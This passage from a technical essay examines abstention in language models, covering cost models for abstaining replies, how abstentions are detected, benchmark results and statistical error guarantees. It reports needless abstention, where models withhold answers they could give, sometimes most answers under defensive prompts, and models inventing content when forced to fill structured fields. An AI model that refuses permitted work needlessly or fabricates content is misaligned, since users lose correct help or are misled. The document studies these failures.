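Tomov and colleagues use "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" as an example of a question with several right answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas. It does have several right answers across the patient population, but some of these drugs may be unsafe for a particular patient. Metformin, for example, is usually ruled out in severe kidney disease. A model whose answers perfectly matched the overall frequencies would have no epistemic uncertainty by their definition, yet it could recommend the wrong drug to the person asking. The question is better treated as ambiguous because it leaves out facts about the patient that the model could ask for.

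The best response to a creative request also depends on the reader, but a clarifying question may not help, since people often don't know what they want until they see it. If 70% of readers would like a story, η(x) is 0.7 for an unknown reader, and Chow's rule with c = 0.2 withholds the story, just as it withholds a date that has a 70% chance of being right. But the other 30% of readers differ in taste, and a second story might please them. If a user has an independent 70% chance of liking each of three suggested cat names, the chance of liking at least one is 97%. Three different dates for the same event would leave the user to guess which is right.

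Tutoring and peer review, where experts make different but valid choices, fall in between. A model's probabilities may not reflect this variety. When Daheim and Gurevych asked Qwen3-14B to predict review scores without examples, it gave one score a probability close to 1 and the others close to 0. They recommend collecting several labels for each input, because with only one, another teacher's equally good strategy would count as an error. With several labels, η(x) can estimate the share of teachers who would approve of a reply, but a particular student may still learn more from a reply that most teachers would reject.

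## What does an abstention cost when it is itself text?

Chow's rule treats a rejection as a symbol with no content and assigns every rejection the same cost, c. When a language model abstains, it writes a reply. That reply may include a pointer to the right answer, half of that answer, or a false claim that nobody knows it. These replies affect the user too differently for a single value of c to cover them all.

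### Five ways of not answering

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists five kinds of abstaining expression. The table adds an example of each and a way it could be wrong.

| Kind of expression | Illustration | How such a reply could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't assist | "I can't help with that." | The model could have helped |
| It refutes the question | "Einstein never won a second Nobel Prize." | The premise may be true |
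| It gives several perspectives without preferring one | "Some historians call the Middle Ages dark, and others reject the term." | The evidence may settle the matter |
| It sees a risk and answers cautiously, with a disclaimer | "The usual dose is one tablet, but ask a pharmacist first." | The dose may be wrong |
| It lacks knowledge or certainty | "I don't know when the bridge opened." | The model may have known |

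Only the bare "I can't help with that" resembles the theory's empty symbol. The reply about Einstein gives the user everything there is to know, yet a researcher who counts it as an abstention will record a loss of coverage. The reply about the tablet is an answer with a warning, and it can do as much harm as any other wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues also distinguish full abstention from partial abstention, as when a model writes that it can't answer and then offers a guess. They represent the degree of abstention by a number between 0 and 1, where an intermediate value describes a single reply that partly answers and partly abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener's selection function can also take intermediate values, but there a value of 0.5 means tossing a coin to decide whether to give the label.

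Their definition of abstention includes declining a harmful request. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two: a model refuses when a request is harmful or disallowed, even if it could comply, and abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Chow's threshold doesn't apply to refusals, because a higher chance of being right is a reason to answer instead of abstaining but not a reason to comply with a harmful request, where a correct answer may be the worst outcome.

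### A cost for each text

The constant c can be replaced by c(x, a), the expected cost of giving the abstaining text a in reply to the question x. As in proposal one, η(x) is the chance that the model's answer is acceptable, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − η(x). The system should answer if

1 − η(x) ≤ the smallest c(x, a) among the abstaining texts it could write,

and otherwise return the abstaining text with that smallest cost.

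Suppose someone asks a city's chatbot for the deadline to appeal a parking fine. The deadline is also printed on the back of the notice. The model's answer has an 85% chance of being right. The costs below are invented, on a scale where a wrong deadline costs 1, so answering has an expected cost of 0.15.

| Abstaining reply | Cost | Chance of being right needed to answer | Decision at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
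| "I don't know." | 0.30 | 70% | Answer |
| "I don't know, but the deadline is on the back of your notice." | 0.05 | 95% | Abstain |
| "The city hasn't published a deadline." | 0.90 | 10% | Answer |

After a bare "I don't know", the user has to start searching. Following the pointer to the notice takes only a moment, so that reply is better than an answer the model is fairly confident in. The false claim about the city is nearly as bad as a wrong deadline, because the user may stop looking and miss the real one. If the model could abstain only by making that claim, it should answer even when it is probably wrong.

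The costs also depend on the question. In a pub quiz, "I don't know" might cost almost nothing, and a pointer to an encyclopedia would be useless before the round ends.

The pointer can be wrong. If the deadline isn't on the notice, the user loses time and may give up, at a cost of, say, 0.60. If the pointer is right 90% of the time, abstaining has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105, which is still better than answering. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected cost rises to 0.16, and the system should answer. An abstention that contains a claim therefore needs its own confidence estimate, which the reject symbol in the theory never did. The system can then compare the abstention with other texts by expected utility, as in proposal three.

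The cost may also depend on whether the withheld answer was right. "This question has no answer" is a harmful reply when the model had the right answer and a reasonable one when no answer exists. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, allow for this by giving separate rewards to four outcomes: trusting a right answer, trusting a wrong one, withholding a right one and withholding a wrong one. If R is the gain from trusting a right answer instead of withholding it, and W is the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of trusting it, the system should answer when its confidence exceeds

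W / (R + W).

With Chow's costs and c = 0.3, R is 0.3 and W is 0.7, so the threshold is 70%, as before. If withholding a right answer costs 0.9 and withholding a wrong one still costs 0.3, R rises to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 44%.

### Did the model abstain?

Anyone can count a classifier's rejections. For text, a program or a person has to decide whether each reply is an abstention, so coverage is an estimate.

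The easiest way to detect an abstention is to search for set phrases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) does this in a test with questions about images and documents, with about half the questions altered so that they have no reliable answer. Phrase matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can count an answer as an abstention. For example, "It's K2, though I don't know who named it" answers the question but contains a typical abstention phrase.

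A judging model can use the whole reply. Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label separately whether a reply expressed an abstention and whether it attempted an answer. On 200 replies, its abstention labels matched human labels 89% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.78). It found abstentions in 44% of the replies, compared with 46% for people, so the estimated coverage was nearly right.

That accuracy depended on the mix of replies. The figures imply that the judge missed about 14% of the abstentions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the other replies as abstentions. These errors nearly cancel when abstentions make up almost half of the sample. For a system that abstains on 10% of questions, a judge with the same error rates would report an abstention rate of 16%. The errors would also affect selective risk, because the calculation would leave out some answers and include some abstentions.

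The way partial abstentions are counted can change measured coverage far more than judging errors do. Lim and colleagues altered the internal activations of several models to make them abstain on questions they would otherwise have answered. Of 300 replies from Qwen3.5-9B, 28% were full abstentions, 60% both abstained and attempted an answer, 7% only answered, and the rest were unusable. Coverage is therefore 7% if only plain answers count, and 67% if every attempted answer counts. Of the 180 mixed replies, 173 rejected the question's premise, and very few were hedged guesses. The choice of what to count made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B, because 97% of its replies were full abstentions and 1% were partial.

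### AbstentionBench and newer models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the datasets into six scenarios:

- questions with no known answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer may have changed since the model's training
- questions whose answer depends on personal views
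- questions about a situation that lacks a necessary fact, such as how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg/kg and the dog's weight is missing
- questions where the user's intention is unclear.

The researchers produced more questions with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided answering directly, including detailed replies that answered only some parts of the question. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

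The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from almost 100% on one dataset to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Among Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Allowing one of them to reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. An instruction describing when to abstain helped models abstain when they should, without causing many more needless abstentions.

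These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1, and mostly concern flaws in the question rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering", so the researchers didn't need a judge to detect abstentions.

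When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time. The two Gemini models abstained on about 6% of responses, the three Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

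Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was available. But a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to abstain, depending on its chance of guessing correctly and how harmful an error would be. Such a model also can't notice when the right answer has been removed, so the average increase in abstentions may be small partly because the subject matter is unfamiliar.

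How often a model abstains also depends heavily on its instructions, so a measured abstention rate describes the model and its prompt together. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on about 12% of requests by default and 82% with a defensive prompt. For Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the figures were 19% and 92%.

### Forms that leave no room to abstain

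Many language models write for programs, filling in JSON, a format with named fields. A field may accept only values from a fixed list. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how this affects abstention in 13 models. In one task, a model had to describe the public's reaction to a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies. It was not given the text of the replies, so any concrete description was invented.

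Each model did the task in three formats: prose, a form whose fields accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and a form that required a concrete value in every field. The table shows how often some of the models made up a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way to abstain | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
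| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always abstained in prose, but under the strict form it acted as a classifier with no reject option. Under that form, an instruction not to infer any sentiment made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three of the five other models that Usman tested with that instruction.

The "insufficient evidence" value is almost exactly Chow's reject symbol, since it has no content and it is clear whether the model used it. Yet all nine open-weight models invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials even when they could choose this value. Usman then ran five of them with software that blocks any token the form doesn't allow. In 203 trials, they never abstained on the three fields that described the reaction. They abstained 12 times on a fourth field, for the level of controversy, after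 filling in the others.

A model can abstain more easily in a free-text field than in one with a fixed list of options. In a second task, the models had to summarise a support call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 made up the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the mood field had a fixed list. It never made up a quotation, and wrote in the free-text quotation field that none was available.

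Claude Haiku got its 0% in the strict form by explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A program that expects JSON would treat that reply as a crash, a problem Usman calls the refusal tax. In the support task, Claude Opus instead returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. The program would still fail, but whoever maintains it could see why. An explanation that helps a person can stop a program, so the harm done by an abstention written as text depends on who or what receives it.

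### What users lose, and what happens next

Needless abstentions deprive users of correct answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues measured this loss by adding a second model that checks each answer and can replace it with "I don't know". The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about images.

| Set-up | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: abstained |
|---|---|---|
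| One model | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| One model, with a prompt stressing the consequences of errors | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Two models, ordinary prompt | 38.2% | 82.9% |

The prompt added 40 abstentions per 100 unanswerable questions and lost one right answer per 100 answerable ones. The checking model added 82 abstentions but lost 22.5 right answers. Whether the checking model is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If a lost right answer is as bad as a made-up one, and we ignore other changes, the checking model does more harm than good when fewer than about 22% of questions are unanswerable; in the benchmark, about half are.

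Abstaining language can also affect trust. In their survey, Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less confident in the system and less willing to accept its responses. This is harmful if the response was right but helpful if it was wrong. The style of abstention matters too. In a study by Wester and colleagues, also described in the survey, people generally preferred denials that diverted them to something else.

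An abstention doesn't have to end the exchange. Wen and colleagues recommend following it with a question to the user or a search for more information. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) studied systems that try again after abstaining. Their main method takes the model's ten most probable answers, has a second model estimate whether each is right, and returns the best one if the combined confidence is high enough.

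In a test of a very small model on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, trying again at one threshold raised coverage from 62.6% to 72.4% and the error rate from 19.9% to 21.8%. Lowering the original threshold to reach the same coverage would have given an error rate of 22.6%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than with the second attempt.

The possibility of another attempt changes the price of the first abstention. Suppose an attempt costs k, settles a share s of the questions with an error rate e, and leaves the rest at the old price c. The new price of abstaining is

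k + s · e + (1 − s) · c.

With k = 0.01, s = 0.3, e = 0.1 and c = 0.2, this comes to 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.18. The penalty for abstaining is now slightly lower, so the system should require 82% confidence for its first answer instead of 80%.

Varshney and Baral consider human help the most reliable option in fields such as biomedicine, where errors can have serious consequences. Their system shows a person two to five candidate answers, and they count this as a success if the right answer is among them, which assumes that the person will recognise it. Their calculation also leaves out the person's time, which is a large part of what c should represent when a clerk takes over from a classifier.

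### How benchmarks set the price

Every way of scoring a benchmark sets a penalty for abstention, even if nobody states it. The table compares four measures from the survey by Wen and colleagues.

| Measure | What it counts | Score for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention accuracy | Right answers and warranted abstentions, as a share of all questions | The share of unanswerable questions |
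| Abstention recall | Warranted abstentions, as a share of these and all wrong answers | 100% |
| Reliable accuracy | Right answers, as a share of all answers | Undefined |
| Effective reliability | Right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions | 0 |

Abstention accuracy counts a needless abstention as an error, so a model that correctly classifies a question as answerable scores best by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues criticise the same incentive in ordinary benchmarks. Wilcox and colleagues use this measure, and their highest-scoring model, ChatGPT Astra, reached 0.541. A program that always abstained would have scored about 0.5, because half of their questions lacked the right option.

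Recall has the opposite fault, since needless abstentions do not lower it. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, but relied on recall because precision was generally high. That reasoning would be riskier for models that abstain as often as those in the Arctic test.

Effective reliability gives the same 1, 0 and −1 points as *TruthRL*, and this scoring is equivalent to Chow's rule with c = 0.5. Other benchmarks give partial credit for abstentions, including *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in an image, which also reports the number of abstentions beside the scores. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14, so the size of the credit affects GPT-5's score much more.

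Each of these four measures scores all abstaining texts the same. Wen and colleagues suggest scoring partial abstentions by a weighted sum of the answer and the abstention in the reply, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Researchers disagree about who should set the value of abstaining relative to answering. Wen and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to decide how to combine confidence, answerability and human values into a decision. They also propose adapting abstention to each user, such as to how much caution that person will tolerate. Subramani and colleagues want users to set the four rewards for the task at hand. In their examples, an agent that trades shares needs more than 90% confidence, while a summary for a course project needs only 50%. Kalai and colleagues put the relative value in the question itself, through confidence targets.

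A user can reasonably judge how bad an error would be, but would struggle to do the same for every reply the model might give instead. The developer knows more about those replies but less about what the user stands to lose. Sometimes the decision falls to someone who may not realise they are making it, because adding a required form field with no value for missing evidence rules out abstention for that field. Usman therefore recommends adding such a value to every required field with a fixed list of values, and having the people who review prompts review the forms too.

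## What the statistical guarantees cover

An error rate measured on a sample of answers only estimates the rate on future answers. Several methods guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the future rate stays below a chosen level. Lee and colleagues bound the rate of answers that fail to entail the reference, and Mohri and Hashimoto bound the rate of texts that still contain a false claim after filtering.

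### From ten errors to an upper bound

The procedure is the same as Geifman and El-Yaniv's for classifiers, except that a correctness function or a person has to mark the answers to the calibration questions. For a given confidence threshold, the developer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

Suppose the threshold accepts 200 answers and 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5.0%. If the true rate were 8.3%, a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates so few errors would be even less likely. The 95% upper bound is therefore 8.3%. In general, for k errors among m accepted answers, the bound is the largest rate R for which

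P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Here Bin(m, R) is the number of errors among m independent answers that are each wrong with probability R, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure, 0.05 in the example. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. A developer with a target of 10% can use the threshold, but one with a target of 8% needs a stricter threshold or more data. The 95% means that if many developers drew fresh calibration samples, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

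*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to language models and compares it with Hoeffding's inequality, which is quicker to compute. Hoeffding's formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the observed rate. For the 10 errors in 200, it gives 13.7%, so the same data would miss the 10% target.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each must pass at 99.5% confidence, and the bound for 10 errors in 200 rises to 10.4%, just above the 10% target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ of 5%, but an early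 failure by chance ends the search. If no threshold passes, neither method gives a guarantee.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if none of them are wrong. A 1% limit requires at least 299.

### Few errors, or a set that contains a right answer

COIN limits the errors among single answers. Its tests used a δ of 5% and half of each dataset for calibration. Wang and colleagues report the share of the model's right answers that the system keeps, not the share of questions answered. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the system kept 85% of the right answers at a target error rate of 15%, which works out to answering about 83% of the questions.

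Other methods return a set of answers and guarantee that most sets contain at least one acceptable answer. (Papers on conformal prediction call the probability of this "coverage", which is not the share of questions answered.) For a classifier, a program can go through the whole list of labels and keep every plausible one. Since nobody can list all possible texts, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling:

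1. The program draws an answer from the model.
2. It discards the answer if its length-adjusted probability is too low or if it's too similar to one already in the set.
3. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

Calibration chooses the three thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. It is needed because, in practice, the chance that a draw is acceptable is unknown and varies from question to question. If every draw had a known 40% chance of being acceptable, five draws would all fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which would meet a 10% target without calibration. Quach and colleagues tested the method on radiology reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. The average share of sets without an acceptable answer often matched the target and never exceeded it.

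The two guarantees are very different for a user. Quach and colleagues count a set of five dates with one right answer as a success, although 80% of the dates are wrong. A radiologist may be able to pick out the right report from five drafts, but someone who asks for a date usually can't tell which of the five is right.

Sampling may also never reach an acceptable answer. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) found in *SAFER* that an earlier method, TRON, exceeded its target failure rate because its calibration left out questions where this happened. With a target of 3%, more than 6% of TRON's sets for one model on TriviaQA contained no acceptable answer. SAFER counts these questions as failures. It first finds the smallest number of draws for which the upper bound on the failure rate is at most α, and returns no sets if even the maximum number of draws is too few. It then removes uncertain answers,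 allowing at most a share β of the successful sets to lose all their acceptable answers. The combined limit on the share of sets with no acceptable answer is α + (1 − α)β, which is 14.5% when α = 5% and β = 10%.

| Method and dataset | What counts as a failure | Limit | Measured | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN, CommonsenseQA | A wrong answer among those given | 15% | 14.2% | One answer to about 83% of questions |
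| COIN, TriviaQA | A wrong answer among those given | 15% | 12.6% | One answer or none |
| SAFER, TriviaQA | A set with no acceptable answer | 14.5% | 12.5–13.8% | A set of answers |
| SAFER, CoQA | A set with no acceptable answer | 32.5% | 27.4–31.5% | A set of answers |

The COIN figures are for Qwen2.5-14B, and the SAFER ranges cover five models. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, SAFER's second stage reduced the average set size from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

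### The label defines the error

All these guarantees limit how often the correctness function marks an answer, or every answer in a set, as wrong. On TriviaQA, COIN counts an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.7, but such measures can give a high score to a date that is one day off. Quach and colleagues count a news summary as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35. They count a radiology report as correct if software extracts the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. Those labels record which findings are present, so a report that puts a finding on the wrong side of the chest could still count as correct.

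SAFER kept failure rates within its limits under four correctness functions: sentence similarity, word overlap, entailment in both directions and a judging model. But that doesn't show which function is right. For OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA, with the same settings and a very loose limit of 55%, the failure rate was 9.6% by word overlap, 13.4% by entailment and 8.4% by the judging model.

Quach and colleagues partly address this. They prove that the guarantee also holds for real acceptability if the correctness function is strict, meaning it never accepts a bad answer. A strict function may reject good answers, which leads to more abstentions or larger sets but doesn't break the guarantee. A lenient function can break it by accepting bad answers. If 12 more of the 200 accepted answers were wrong but had been judged correct, the true number of errors would be 22, or 11% of the sample, which is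 above the calculated bound of 8.3%.

Random labelling errors tend not to push the error rate above its target. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, randomly flipped calibration labels for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, with a 10% target. Flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. The real error rate also fell, from 7.0% to 2.8% and then 0.2%. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mostly mark correct answers as wrong, which makes the threshold stricter. A judge that shares the model's misconceptions makes the threshold looser, because it marks as correct the confident errors that the threshold is supposed to catch.

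### Averages and subgroups

The guarantee applies to the average over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of the accepted answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are to hard ones, with an error rate of 21%. The average is 5%, which understates the risk for someone with a hard question. Quach and colleagues warn that their guarantee may not hold for a particular type of input. In tests by Salem and colleagues, a single threshold kept the average error rate below 10%, but the rate in the worst-affected difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70–96% of trials.

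Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group in a hierarchy: all questions, then subject areas, then easy, medium and hard questions within each area. They divide δ by the number of groups so that all the guarantees hold at once. The system first checks a new question against the threshold for its most specific group. If that group has no valid threshold, or the model's confidence is below it, the system tries the next broader group, and it abstains if the question fails at every level. They set each broader group's threshold using only the calibration questions left unanswered at the narrower levels, since the system will apply it only to such questions.

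The table shows the results on ARC Challenge with a target of 10%.

| Model | Errors with no abstention | Errors, single threshold | Answered, single threshold | Errors, group thresholds | Answered, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 1.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 6.7% | 69.5% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3% | 5.4% | 29.4% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

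The group thresholds protected the hard questions mainly by reducing how many questions were answered. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold so that the same share of questions was answered, it protected the groups about as well as the group thresholds did in five of six comparisons. They acknowledge this but argue that a developer wouldn't know in advance which share is safe, whereas the hierarchy finds it automatically.

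The single threshold also failed more often than it should have. With δ at 5%, the measured error rate exceeded 10% in 9–11% of trials. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but the binomial bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that their method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number tried. Chance variation in the test questions probably contributes too.

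Finer groups need more labels. The researchers drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions, and no group can be as narrow as one user's question. The method gives every group the same limit on errors but does not equalise the share of questions answered, so a group of hard questions may meet the limit by getting hardly any answers.

### Meeting the target by answering almost nothing

Some models can meet an error limit only by withholding most of their answers. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers every question, α the target and p the share of questions answered. At most αp of all the answers can be errors that the system returns. In the best case, everything it withholds is wrong, which accounts for another 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share withheld must satisfy

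1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte calculated this minimum for a target error rate of 10%, averaging the error rates of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, where the models were wrong 44.1% of the time, a system must withhold at least 37.9% of answers. On NQ Open, with an error rate of 80.4%, it must withhold at least 78.2%. A better score, a tighter bound or a larger calibration set cannot lower these figures. Real scores are imperfect, so actual systems must withhold more. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the most powerful of the three bounds Kotte tested could certify only 80 at strict targets.

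The minimum also depends on how answers are labeled. Kotte used exact match for these two datasets. Feng and colleagues estimate that, on a different dataset, 30% of the answers marked wrong were right. If the same were true of TriviaQA, the true error rate would be 30.9% and the minimum would fall to 23.2%.

A guarantee can also cover the share of questions answered. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds the error among accepted outputs, the probability of accepting an output and the overall utility of the system together. A developer could then require at most 10% errors and at least half of the questions answered. This prevents a system from meeting the error limit by answering almost nothing, but it can't make a weak model meet both requirements. Kotte's formula can identify impossible targets in advance. For example, a model that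 is wrong more than 55% of the time can't answer at least half of the questions with at most 10% errors.

### When the questions, the prompt or the model changes

The binomial calculation assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Quach and colleagues note that this excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous ones, and most chatbots are used for such conversations.

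A modest change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix with 50% hard ones. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which might have built the failure into the test. But when they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31–39% of trials across the three models. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level mostly prevented this, because the error rate within each level doesn't depend on how many questions come from the others.

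Changing the prompt can do more damage. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the system with the old threshold answered 67% of the questions, with an error rate of 20.3%. Recalibrating reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36%. A prompt in formal academic language made almost no difference.

A new or compressed model needs its own calibration, and it may then answer far fewer questions. Salem and colleagues recalibrated Gemma 3 4B after compressing its parameters to 4 bits. Its error rate stayed below the target, but the share of questions it answered fell from 29% to 6%.

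The simplest of the three kinds of repair researchers have tried is to label new data. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B to ARC Challenge from another multiple-choice test, 25 labelled ARC questions were too few to certify any threshold. The system could answer 28% of the questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. On TriviaQA, though, it answered nothing however many new labels they used. The change of dataset can't have been the only obstacle there, so either the error rate was too high or the confidence score was too poor.

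Another repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses prompt similarity to set the weights, and reports that this brings answer sets closer to their guaranteed success rate on MMLU, another multiple-choice test. The weighting can correct for a change in the questions people ask, but not for a new model that answers the same questions differently.

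The third repair adjusts the threshold during use, according to feedback on the answers given. Kotte found that this reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% under gradual change, but didn't work for sudden moves to a harder dataset. In 14 of 16 such moves, the error rate exceeded the target both with a fixed threshold and with every adjustment speed tested. A monitor that received the correct label for every output certified none of the 16, which was right, but someone has to supply those labels while the system is running.

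### What a guarantee can decide between the proposals

A developer can put any confidence score into this procedure, whether it comes from token probabilities, semantic classes or a trained rejector. As with claim removal, a bad score only reduces how much the system can return. Salem and colleagues compared scores for Qwen3-4B at the same target. The system could answer 85% of the questions with token entropy, 77% with a trained combination of scores, and 5% with a probe on the model's activations. The share answered is therefore a fair way to choose between scores once the label and the target are fixed, which settles part of the dispute between proposals one and two.

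A statistical guarantee doesn't settle which label to use. If one system has an error rate of at most 10% by exact match and another has at most 10% according to a judging model, the guarantees cover different kinds of error, and the second system may answer more questions only because its judge accepts answers that exact match would reject. Proposal four uses yet another definition, counting either any text with a false claim or the share of claims that are false. Kotte's method also accepts graded losses between 0 and 1, so proposal three can have a guarantee on average loss, but someone still has to choose the loss. A model trained to abstain, as in proposal five, has no threshold to adjust. A developer can calculate an upper bound on its error rate, but if the bound is too high, the developer has to retrain the model or add a gate.

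A labelled sample therefore removes the need for sound probabilities, but the guarantee still depends on a sound correctness function. If that function scores a wrong date as fully correct or rejects a good cat name, the guarantee will be statistically valid for the wrong quantity.
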